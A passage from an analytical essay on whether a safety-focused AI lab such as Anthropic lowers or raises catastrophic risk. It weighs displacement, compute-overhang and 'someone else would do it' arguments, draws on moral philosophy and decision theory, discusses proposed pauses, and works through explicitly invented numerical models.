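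The pauses are weaker evidence of caution than they first appear. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and a more careful lab might have prevented the failures. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had closed new sign-ups for its most expensive subscription, so slowing down may have been less of a sacrifice than usual. The index's reviewers, who finished collecting evidence before either pause, wanted OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety group. They also wanted it to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff adopt it widely.

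The displacement argument depends on a much more reckless rival than OpenAI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the careful lab builds the decisive system, 22 per cent if a lab like OpenAI does, and 35 per cent if a really careless one does. If the careful lab displaces a lab like OpenAI nine times in ten and the careless one otherwise, it lowers the risk by an average of 3.3 percentage points. If it always displaces the careless lab, it lowers the risk by 15 points. Anthropic's best case is therefore that it keeps a company like xAI out of the lead. But the labs that are weakest on safety are often the least likely to build the decisive system first.

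Defenders can answer that Anthropic should be compared with the OpenAI that would exist without it, not with today's OpenAI. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have faced less pressure to write safety policies, and its safety staff would have had no obvious competitor to join. GovAI notes that frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful, the visible safety gap between the two companies understates how much good Anthropic has done, though that good comes from influencing competitors rather than displacing them.

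### When every lab makes the same claim

OpenAI began as the safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic as the safer alternative to OpenAI. As Soares, writing as So8res (2026), observes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, leaders of AI companies regularly excuse building something so dangerous by saying they can race more safely than the competition, but at most one of them can be the safest.

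An outsider should learn almost nothing from a lab's claim to be safer than its rivals, because careless labs have as much reason to make it as careful ones. Suppose an outsider thinks it 50 per cent likely that a lab is much safer than its rivals. If 95 per cent of safer labs would call themselves safer and 90 per cent of ordinary ones would too, hearing the claim raises the probability to only 51 per cent. Founders' sincere confidence is also poor evidence, because people who overrate their own judgment are more likely to think that they should be the ones to build dangerous technology.

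OpenAI's history makes the problem worse for Anthropic. Samin points out that OpenAI once attracted talented people with its nonprofit structure, and argues that Anthropic now does the same with its talk of safety. Anthropic's founders lost trust in OpenAI's leadership and left about five years after it started. Their case for founding a new lab implies that a lab founded for safety can drift from that purpose within five years. Anthropic is now about as old as OpenAI was then, and it has dropped its main promise to pause.

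Some of Anthropic's staff have doubts too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said the warning was not mainly about Anthropic, but according to Soares, Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately.

The best reply is that labs making the same claim may not be equally safe, and outsiders can look for behaviour that a careless lab would be reluctant to copy. If 60 per cent of safer labs but only 20 per cent of ordinary ones would make a certain sacrifice, seeing a lab make it raises the probability that the lab is safer from the example's 50 per cent to 75 per cent. If 30 per cent of safer labs and 60 per cent of ordinary ones would abandon a demanding promise, seeing the same lab do so lowers the probability from 75 to 60 per cent. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic's record contains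 both kinds of evidence.

The two founding claims are also compatible, since OpenAI could be safer than Google and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. The July index ranks them in that order, which counts in Anthropic's favour, though the differences are small and the top two tie on existential safety. Judging by the evidence now available to outsiders, the safety gap is probably modest between Anthropic and OpenAI and much larger between Anthropic and xAI.

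A stronger test would come if Anthropic were clearly ahead with a highly capable model. It has promised to delay in that case until it can show that the risk is contained. But the promise lapses once Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

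## Whether "someone else would do it" is a good excuse

Some critics accept that rivals would soon do most of a careful lab's work if it closed, but they don't think this entitles the lab to do that work. The dispute is older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will take the job.

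Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, pointed out that every hired killer and torturer could use this excuse, since there is always somebody else willing to do the work. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases. But anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute, because taking the job seems to make nothing worse.

### Replies from philosophy

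A similar excuse is that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village. Each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. When they return a week later, they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm like this is responsible for a hundredth of it.

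This is a good answer to a lab that dismisses its effect on timelines as only a few days. But it doesn't answer the chemist, because a colleague would build the weapons anyway, whereas the villagers keep a hundred beans if one bandit stays at home.

People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe "that". The chemist is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in his position did the same, the result would be no worse. The answer changes if we leave out what other people will do, but ignoring them can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be the only one without weapons.

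Glover prefers to look for consequences that the chemist has overlooked. If the chemist turns the job down, he can do useful research instead. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some small effects grow by prompting others to do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover admits that these consequences aren't always enough reason to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to accept.

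Investors, governments and potential staff notice when a frontier lab enters the race and would notice if it left, so these effects are larger for a lab than for the chemist. The effects can also favour staying, and Anthropic, for instance, says its place at the frontier lets it set an example.

Glover also imagines the chemist taking the job to do it badly, working just hard enough to keep it. This is close to "better us than them", because a keener chemist would get more done in his place. Glover worries that the chemist would have to lie constantly, and that the habit might spread to the rest of his life. A lab can be open about its caution, but if it works too slowly it loses its place among the leading labs, much as the chemist would lose his job.

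Others reject the excuse whatever the consequences. Glover names their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks that a traveller who refuses puts his own moral purity above other people's lives. We might admire someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

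Anthropic is more like the traveller than the chemist, since it claims to make the outcome better, not just leave it unchanged. But a lab has to guess what its rivals would do and makes money if it goes ahead, whereas the traveller knows what will happen if he refuses and earns nothing by shooting.

### When ten groups use the same excuse

Conjecture called this reasoning "dangerous decision theory" in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that if every alignment researcher thought this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

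Suppose ten safety-minded groups are each deciding whether to build frontier models. Each expects its work at the frontier to do as much good as delaying dangerous AI by one month. If one group stays out, the other nine do most of what it would have done, and dangerous AI arrives only half a month later. If more groups stay out, fewer are left to replace their work. The figures in the table are invented and are all in months.

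| Groups that stay out | Delay to dangerous AI | Good they give up | Net effect of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 7 | +3.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Each group looks at the top row and decides to build. All ten estimates are correct, and they add up to five months of acceleration. But together the groups bring dangerous AI forward by twenty months and do ten months' worth of good. By their own standards, they would have done better by all staying out.

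Conjecture also pointed out that any group can speed up AI without asking the others. If each of ten groups has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that acceleration is justified, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence than usual before acting on such an argument.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons like you

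Under standard decision theory, people should consider only what their own choice will cause. Under a rival approach, functional decision theory (FDT), they should consider what happens if everyone who reasons as they do reaches the same conclusion. Two copies of a chess program will make the same move in the same position, although neither move causes the other. Similarly, someone who stays home on election day because one vote won't matter might expect thousands of like-minded people to stay home for the same reason.

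This approach counts only people whose decisions are correlated, whereas "What if everyone did that?" counts everyone. With the numbers in the table, a group should stay out if it expects more than three others to reach the same decision by the same reasoning.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, was one of Anthropic's first investors. People often ask him why he invests in a technology that worries him. He doesn't think AI would have arrived much later without his money, but in 2025 he acknowledged that the question was "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective". He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and that other safety-minded investors had similar policies.

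Tallinn was open to improving the policy, but he said any improvement had to account for how easily well-known founders raise money elsewhere. He can also give away more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly. He conceded that the policy works badly if dangerous AI is very close, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. That should be less of a problem now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

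Tallinn mentioned Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time of their exchange, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Wei Dai had himself proposed a theory closely related to FDT, but he replied that he didn't endorse using such theories here because he was too confused about how to apply them. He said he mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

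His actual reasons resemble the ones Glover discusses. He didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He didn't want to take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

Tallinn answered that he used the term FDT loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts, and that he and Wei Dai seemed similar enough for it to apply. Wei Dai replied that if someone worked out the mathematics, a typical human decision would probably be linked to almost nobody else's, except "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". People differ too much in their ethics, their attitudes to risk and money, and their beliefs about AI. Tallinn and Wei Dai had made opposite decisions about the same company, which somewhat supports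 Wei Dai's view. Someone else added that if a person holds back only because of FDT, people who don't believe in it will carry on as before.

If Wei Dai is right, each group in the table is in the top row and should build, unless it can persuade others to stay out too. The example then shows how much all ten groups could gain from an agreement, but not that one group should withdraw alone.

### Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma

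In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky accepted that when a problem has this form, people should behave as they would want everyone like them to behave. But he denied that AI has this form because too many developers don't want to slow down, which is also why he rejects the comparison with littering. He suspects that some would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world in return for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. He therefore sees little or no correlation between his decision to leave the race and theirs.

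Karnofsky's forecast that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the field is a direct answer to Conjecture, because it is about the whole group and not just one lab. Suppose developers outside the ten groups would replace three quarters of the lost progress. If all ten stayed out, dangerous AI would be delayed by five months instead of twenty, and they would still give up ten months' worth of good, so they should build even if they choose as a group. Staying out is better only if outsiders would replace less than half of the lost progress.

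Carlsmith gives a similar reply in terms of decision theory. He argues that even if a lab should follow the policy it wants everyone with similar reasoning to adopt, actors who "plan to charge ahead regardless" don't reason similarly, so the lab's choice can't influence theirs. He mentions that, under some theories, the lab should perhaps follow the policy such actors would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

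These replies work well when the other developers are reckless, but less well among labs whose leaders say they are worried. Those leaders make much the same argument, that they should build because others will, and their decisions could well be linked. Altman, Musk and Hassabis have since voiced support for pacing frontier AI development, which is weak evidence that more of Anthropic's rivals want to slow down than Karnofsky thought.

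In March 2026, Carlsmith published an essay on capability restraint, his term for slowing, stopping or steering AI development. He works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He argues that restraint may be easier to achieve than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if yours builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense for you to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning is probably not worth that.

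As in Grace's third game, each player should copy the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The ten groups are in a similar position. If nine have stayed out, the tenth would bring dangerous AI forward by three and a half months by joining, for only one month's worth of good, so it should stay out too.

In a stag hunt, predictions can come true because people believe them. A lab that keeps saying its rivals will never stop gives those rivals a reason to keep going. But Carlsmith grants Karnofsky's point that some players may not believe in the danger. They would rush whatever anyone else did and would refuse to sign an agreement, so a law might restrain them where a good example wouldn't. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a single country than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic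 about both. Karnofsky thinks that getting the risk really low requires rules that bind everyone.

### What the excuse demands of those who use it

If the only good reason to build superintelligence is that others are racing to build it, people who give this reason should want everyone to stop. Carlsmith accepts this. He puts the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity's future in double digits, and doesn't think its medical and economic benefits justify that risk. He says the solution, in principle, is to make sure nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He contrasts his position with a bad version of the excuse, in which people say others will build it anyway and they want to be part of the action.

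In the March essay he supports serious work towards an international halt, but he also sees dangers in one. Enforcing a halt could concentrate power in one country or coalition, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Secret research on better methods would be hard to detect. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of the paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. At the faster rate estimated by Whitfill and colleagues, it would take less than two.

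Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips. He calculates that, in an idealised case, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, because that reduction would outweigh the other deaths and disasters that safe superintelligence might have prevented in that year.

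Someone can oppose a particular halt in good faith because it would be unenforceable or would give one government too much power. But a developer who would reject even a fair halt that everyone could verify can't honestly say that it is building AI only because its rivals are racing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was a change from January, when Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the statement, likened his position to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal in comments to CNN.

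According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The labs would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argued that this would mostly change which lab was leading.

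The statement is some evidence of sincerity, because it supports a general halt, which anyone who sincerely makes the excuse should accept. But a conditional offer requires no sacrifice until others accept it and there is a way to verify compliance, and saying that you expect to pause is weaker than promising to. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is ambiguous, because investors might dislike talk of a pause or be impressed by a company that says its technology is powerful enough to need one. A freeze that kept every lab at its current level would also benefit whichever lab was ahead.

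A commitment that Anthropic would be penalized for breaking would be better evidence. One critic suggested that the company sell outsiders the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. Anthropic instead promised to research verification and meet with governments and other labs. The accord it signed with five other companies in September doesn't limit how fast any of them can develop AI.

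Supporting a general halt also doesn't settle what a lab should do if the halt never comes. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. Before joining Anthropic, he wrote that he wished he were more confident it would do so.

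## Adding both offsets to one estimate

Estimating each offset separately and subtracting both from the harm of acceleration gives the wrong answer, because the overhang offset applies only to acceleration that the lab causes, and displacement changes how much it causes.

Let g be the months of progress that a lab contributes. Rivals would have made a share d of it anyway. The lab's presence also prompts them to make r months of extra progress (r is in months here, not a percentage). The lab's net acceleration is

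A = g(1 − d) + r.

Suppose each early month lost adds k percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. By the same reasoning as in the break-even formula, the cost of the acceleration is

kA[1 − (1 − s)v].

The part in square brackets is the share of the loss that remains after the late time gained has made up for some of it. Finally, let p be the chance that this lab builds the decisive system in place of a less careful one, and D the safety gap between them. The lab's being in front then lowers the risk by pD, so the net change in risk is

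kA[1 − (1 − s)v] − pD.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. A lab contributes 6 months of progress, of which rivals would have made 70 per cent anyway, and rivals respond with 1 extra month, so A is 6 × 0.3 + 1, or 2.8 months. If s is 0.5 and v is 1.5, late time makes up for 0.5 × 1.5, or three quarters, of the loss. If k is 0.5 points, the speed-up raises the risk by 0.5 × 2.8 × 0.25, or 0.35 points. If p is 0.1 and D is 5 points, the other offset lowers the risk by 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 points, so the lab lowers the risk by 0.15 points overall.

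Someone who rejected both arguments would attribute 7 months of acceleration and 3.5 points of risk to the lab. Accounting for displacement reduces the risk to 1.4 points, and the overhang offset reduces it further to 0.35. Including the safety gap then changes the estimate from a small harm to a small benefit.

The result is fragile. If a late month is worth no more than an early one (v = 1), the harm from speeding up AI doubles to 0.7 points, and the lab raises the risk by 0.2 points overall. The table also varies r and D. Positive numbers mean the lab makes catastrophe more likely.

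| v | r (months) | Cost (points) | Net change if D = 2 | Net change if D = 5 | Net change if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.23 | +0.03 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.20 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.20 |

The lab does good in eight of the eighteen cases. It does harm in every case where D is 2 points, the gap between the careful lab and a lab like OpenAI in the earlier example. With D at 5 and v at 1.5, it does good if rivals respond with less than 2.2 months of extra progress. With v at 1, that limit falls to 0.2 months, or about six days.

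The table keeps s at 0.5, which may be too generous now that AI helps to develop AI. If s is 1, no time is regained later, so v has no effect and the harm is 1.4 points. The lab would then need a safety gap of 14 points to break even.

The value of k should allow for the danger of waiting. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed to war, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, and might have preferred to risk AGI. Anyone who agrees should use a lower k, or even a negative one. Carlsmith puts the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay at between 0.1 and 1 point. But if he is right, the correction is at most 0.08 points a month, which is small compared with the 0.5 in the example.

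### Why the offsets compete

Ignoring the rivals' response, the lab's 6 months of acceleration would do 3 points of harm with no offsets. Displacement removes 70 per cent of that, or 2.1 points, leaving 0.9. The overhang offset then removes 75 per cent of what is left, so 0.225 points remain, or 7.5 per cent of the original harm. Applying both offsets to the full 3 points would instead subtract 2.1 and 2.25 points, giving −1.35 and wrongly implying that the acceleration made the world safer.

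In the extreme case, rivals would have done all of the lab's work at the same time and don't react to its presence. Then d is 1, r is 0 and A is 0. The lab has done no harm by speeding up AI, but it can't take credit for reducing an overhang either, because its rivals would have reduced it by the same amount on the same date. Similarly, a lab that argues a product would have come out just as soon without it can't also claim that the product gave the public an early warning.

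The conflict is sharper if acceleration is good on balance. If v is 3 and s is still 0.5, the bracket is −0.5, and a lab that displaced nobody would lower the risk by 1.5 points through acceleration alone. With d at 0.7, it lowers the risk by only 0.45 points, so displacement removes 1.05 points of the reduction. The competitive response now lowers the risk too. Someone who holds the strong form of the overhang argument should therefore be pleased when a new lab makes its rivals go faster, but few defenders of careful labs say that.

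One can still believe that acceleration does some good and that the careful lab does more good by being in front. But nobody can consistently claim full credit for both offsets, because overhang reduction requires the lab to have changed the pace of progress and "better us than them" requires it not to have.

A less obvious mistake is to use the same evidence for both d and s. Christiano thinks that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have alerted people to AI progress a few months later. An analyst could treat this as displacement, since something else would have had the same effect, or as a reason to expect slower progress afterwards, since people had already been surprised. Doing both counts the evidence twice. One way to avoid this is to let d cover only what rivals would have achieved by the same date, and s only what they would have achieved between then and the arrival of dangerous AI.

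Even then, a single value of s may not fit the whole speedup. The 1.8 months of progress left after displacement are the part that rivals would have been slowest to make, so they probably used up less slack than the rest. If s is 1 for those months and 0.5 for the rivals' extra month, the harm from the speedup rises from 0.35 to about 1.03 points, and the lab does net harm. If rivals respond by paying for new chip factories, s for their extra month could be above 1, which would raise the harm further.

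### What published verdicts count

Published judgments of Anthropic rarely include numbers, and they differ in what they count. A comment from early 2023 on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* comes fairly close to the whole calculation. The commenter thought OpenAI was probably bad for safety, but that Anthropic could more easily be good for it on balance, because Anthropic sped up AI much less and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives. This is in effect a comparison of A with pD. The commenter had moral misgivings and wouldn't have pursued such a plan personally, and Conjecture asked in reply why not, if the expected impact was good.

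That verdict depended largely on A being small, as it was when Anthropic had not yet sold a product. Anthropic now competes for the lead, which makes both A and p larger, so a favourable answer in 2023 doesn't imply a favourable one today.

Carlsmith's first-pass view in 2025 was that Anthropic does more good than harm. The harms he counts are its part in worsening the race, shortening timelines, and developing and deploying AI in risky ways. The benefits he counts are things a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do, such as setting good industry norms, sharing alignment research and demonstrations of alarming behaviour, switching to automated alignment research at the right time, and arguing for regulation and pauses.

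The formula covers only the two offsets. A lab could provide most of those benefits without displacing anyone, so an analyst has to add them separately, and they could easily outweigh a net effect of 0.15 points. Carlsmith distrusts any case that relies on Anthropic doing such things even when they would cripple its business. He claims no credit for reducing overhang, and he considers displacement only when he imagines the AI landscape without the company. He also doesn't think the verdict on Anthropic settles whether a safety researcher should work there, since someone can do good work at a harmful lab.

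In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says it would be bad on balance if everyone who shares his worries left frontier AI. This view implies a high d and a substantial pD. He gives r little weight because he expects most of any slowdown to come from the loss of capabilities staff.

He doesn't use the overhang argument, but he thinks a slowdown is worth more now than it was ten or twenty years ago, when people would have done little with the extra time. This makes the case for a careful lab harder to judge over time. As more companies became able to do the same work, d rose, which reduced the harm from the lab's contribution. But k also rose, which made each remaining month of acceleration more harmful.

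One LessWrong commenter did offer numbers, in reply to a user who had asked people to score AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent. The commenter guessed that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commenter thought that Anthropic makes things worse by adding to the competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. So the guess includes r and D, but the commenter didn't separately estimate the harm that displaced spending would have done.

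Suppose a share x of Anthropic's spending displaces spending by average labs. Each dollar then has a net effect of −75 + 100x, which is positive only if x is above three quarters. In the earlier illustrative estimate, rivals give up at most about 40 chips in the short run, and about 17 in the long run, for every 100 that a careful lab buys. If other spending works the same way, the net score is about −35 in the short run and −58 in the long run. Someone who accepts the commenter's scores could therefore side with Karnofsky only if they believed displacement was much higher than these estimates.

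The formula also leaves out the harm Anthropic might do if its concern for safety reassures people and keeps good regulations from passing. Because of this possibility, the commenter saw a significant chance, though below 50 per cent, that Anthropic was the worst company in its consequences.

The estimate also leaves out the main harm described by Shaya Zarkesh, who used to lead Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months ago, partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports on the open letter Zarkesh published on December 1. In it, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that only it would take the right precautions has sped up the race and made cooperation between labs harder. The speed-up belongs in r, but the damage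 to cooperation could matter more. If an agreement to slow down would delay dangerous AI by five years, a lab that lowers the chance of that agreement by 5 percentage points reduces the expected delay by three months, which is more than the 2.8 months of acceleration in the example.

The value of D depends on how much time the careful lab has once it is ahead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects a lead of less than a month. The plan draws on both arguments, because it treats late time as especially valuable and needs the careful lab to control that time. If the lead is only a few weeks, the lab can do little with it, and D is smaller than one would expect from the lab's intentions.

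*The MisAnthropic Statement* doesn't compare the world with one where Anthropic doesn't exist, so it leaves out d and p, and doesn't directly contradict Carlsmith.

### Who has to make the case

Because so many inputs are uncertain, people's starting assumptions matter. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* says that anyone who thinks an overhang makes a pause harmful is claiming that a second-order effect (faster progress after the pause) outweighs a first-order one (the time gained). The author accepts that such claims are sometimes true, but thinks people should doubt them until they have looked at the details.

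For a lab that speeds up AI, this means presuming that (1 − s)v is below 1. That is reasonable, since it exceeds 1 only if s is low, v is high, or both. But the presumption counts only against the strong form of the overhang argument, because the weak form requires only that (1 − s)v be above zero.

The presumption counts against r, which is also a second-order effect. In his 2023 exchange with Karnofsky, the critic distrusted the excuse that others would have done the same anyway, partly because one more strong competitor can attract further investment. Someone who wants to ignore indirect effects until there is good evidence for them should ignore r as well. The presumption doesn't count against displacement, because measuring even a lab's first-order effect requires asking what rivals would otherwise have done. In the example, dropping both r and the overhang offset gives a harm of 0.9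 points, compared with 0.35 when both are included.

Conjecture's demand for overwhelming evidence has a different basis. It compared speeding up AI to stealing, which most people think only unusually strong reasons can justify. It argued that venture capital, prestige and excitement over new models all give people an incentive to find such reasons, so even a false case for acceleration will soon have persuasive arguments behind it.

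Shah disagreed about who faces these incentives. He hadn't noticed them at the two places he had worked, an academic centre and DeepMind's alignment team. He thought many alignment researchers felt the opposite pressures, such as discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and a community that gives more status to safety work than to capabilities. He also thought hardly anyone had put effort into persuading safety researchers to advance capabilities. He could name only a few paragraphs by Christiano, one short comment of his own and one short post by Kaj Sotala. He pointed out that "others would do it soon anyway" is only a claim that the harm is small, not an argument for acceleration.

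Shah was probably right about alignment researchers in 2023, but the same can't be said of a frontier lab's founders, investors and staff, who may own shares worth millions. Conjecture's warning applies most strongly to the people best placed to know a lab's real effects.

The other reply was that burdens of proof are a poor substitute for estimates. Shah asked Conjecture to write down equations and put numbers into them. When another commenter said that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good, Shah wished people would argue for this "instead of flatly asserting it". Conjecture answered that more equations wouldn't be a good use of its time, because nobody had a detailed enough model of progress.

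Christiano gave an example of the kind of estimate he wanted, for ordinary safety research that incidentally makes AI more capable. He guessed that safety researchers are 1 to 10 per cent of all AI researchers, that their work speeds up AI about a tenth as much as direct capabilities work does, and that a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. Multiplying the three puts the harm at 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit. He then lowered his estimate to about 1 per cent, because capabilities research accounts for less than a third of everything that shortens timelines.

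Christiano thought many in the safety community would replace the tenth in his estimate with 1, or even 10 for the best alignment work. The harm would then be 10 to 100 per cent of the benefit with a figure of 1, or 100 to 1,000 per cent with a figure of 10. A frontier lab can't use his estimate to defend itself, though, because training more capable models is direct work on capabilities, for which the figure is 1 by definition.

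Giving numbers can also narrow a dispute. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka seemed to disagree widely about ChatGPT, but once they stated their assumptions, the nearest ends of their ranges were only four weeks apart.

But a formula doesn't remove the bias that Conjecture worried about, because people still have to choose the inputs. In the original example, where g is 6 months, the lab lowers the risk by 0.15 points. Nobody knows any of the other seven inputs to within a fifth. If someone who favours the lab keeps g the same and moves each of the others by a fifth in the lab's favour, the lab lowers the risk by 0.78 points, and acceleration itself becomes slightly beneficial. If a sceptic moves each by a fifth the other way, the lab raises the risk by 0.88 points.

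A lab's defenders could answer the charge of bias by showing that the lab still does good when a sceptic chooses the inputs. With the sceptic's figures for everything else, the safety gap would have to be about 15 points for the lab to do good, which was the gap between the careful lab and a really careless one in the earlier example.
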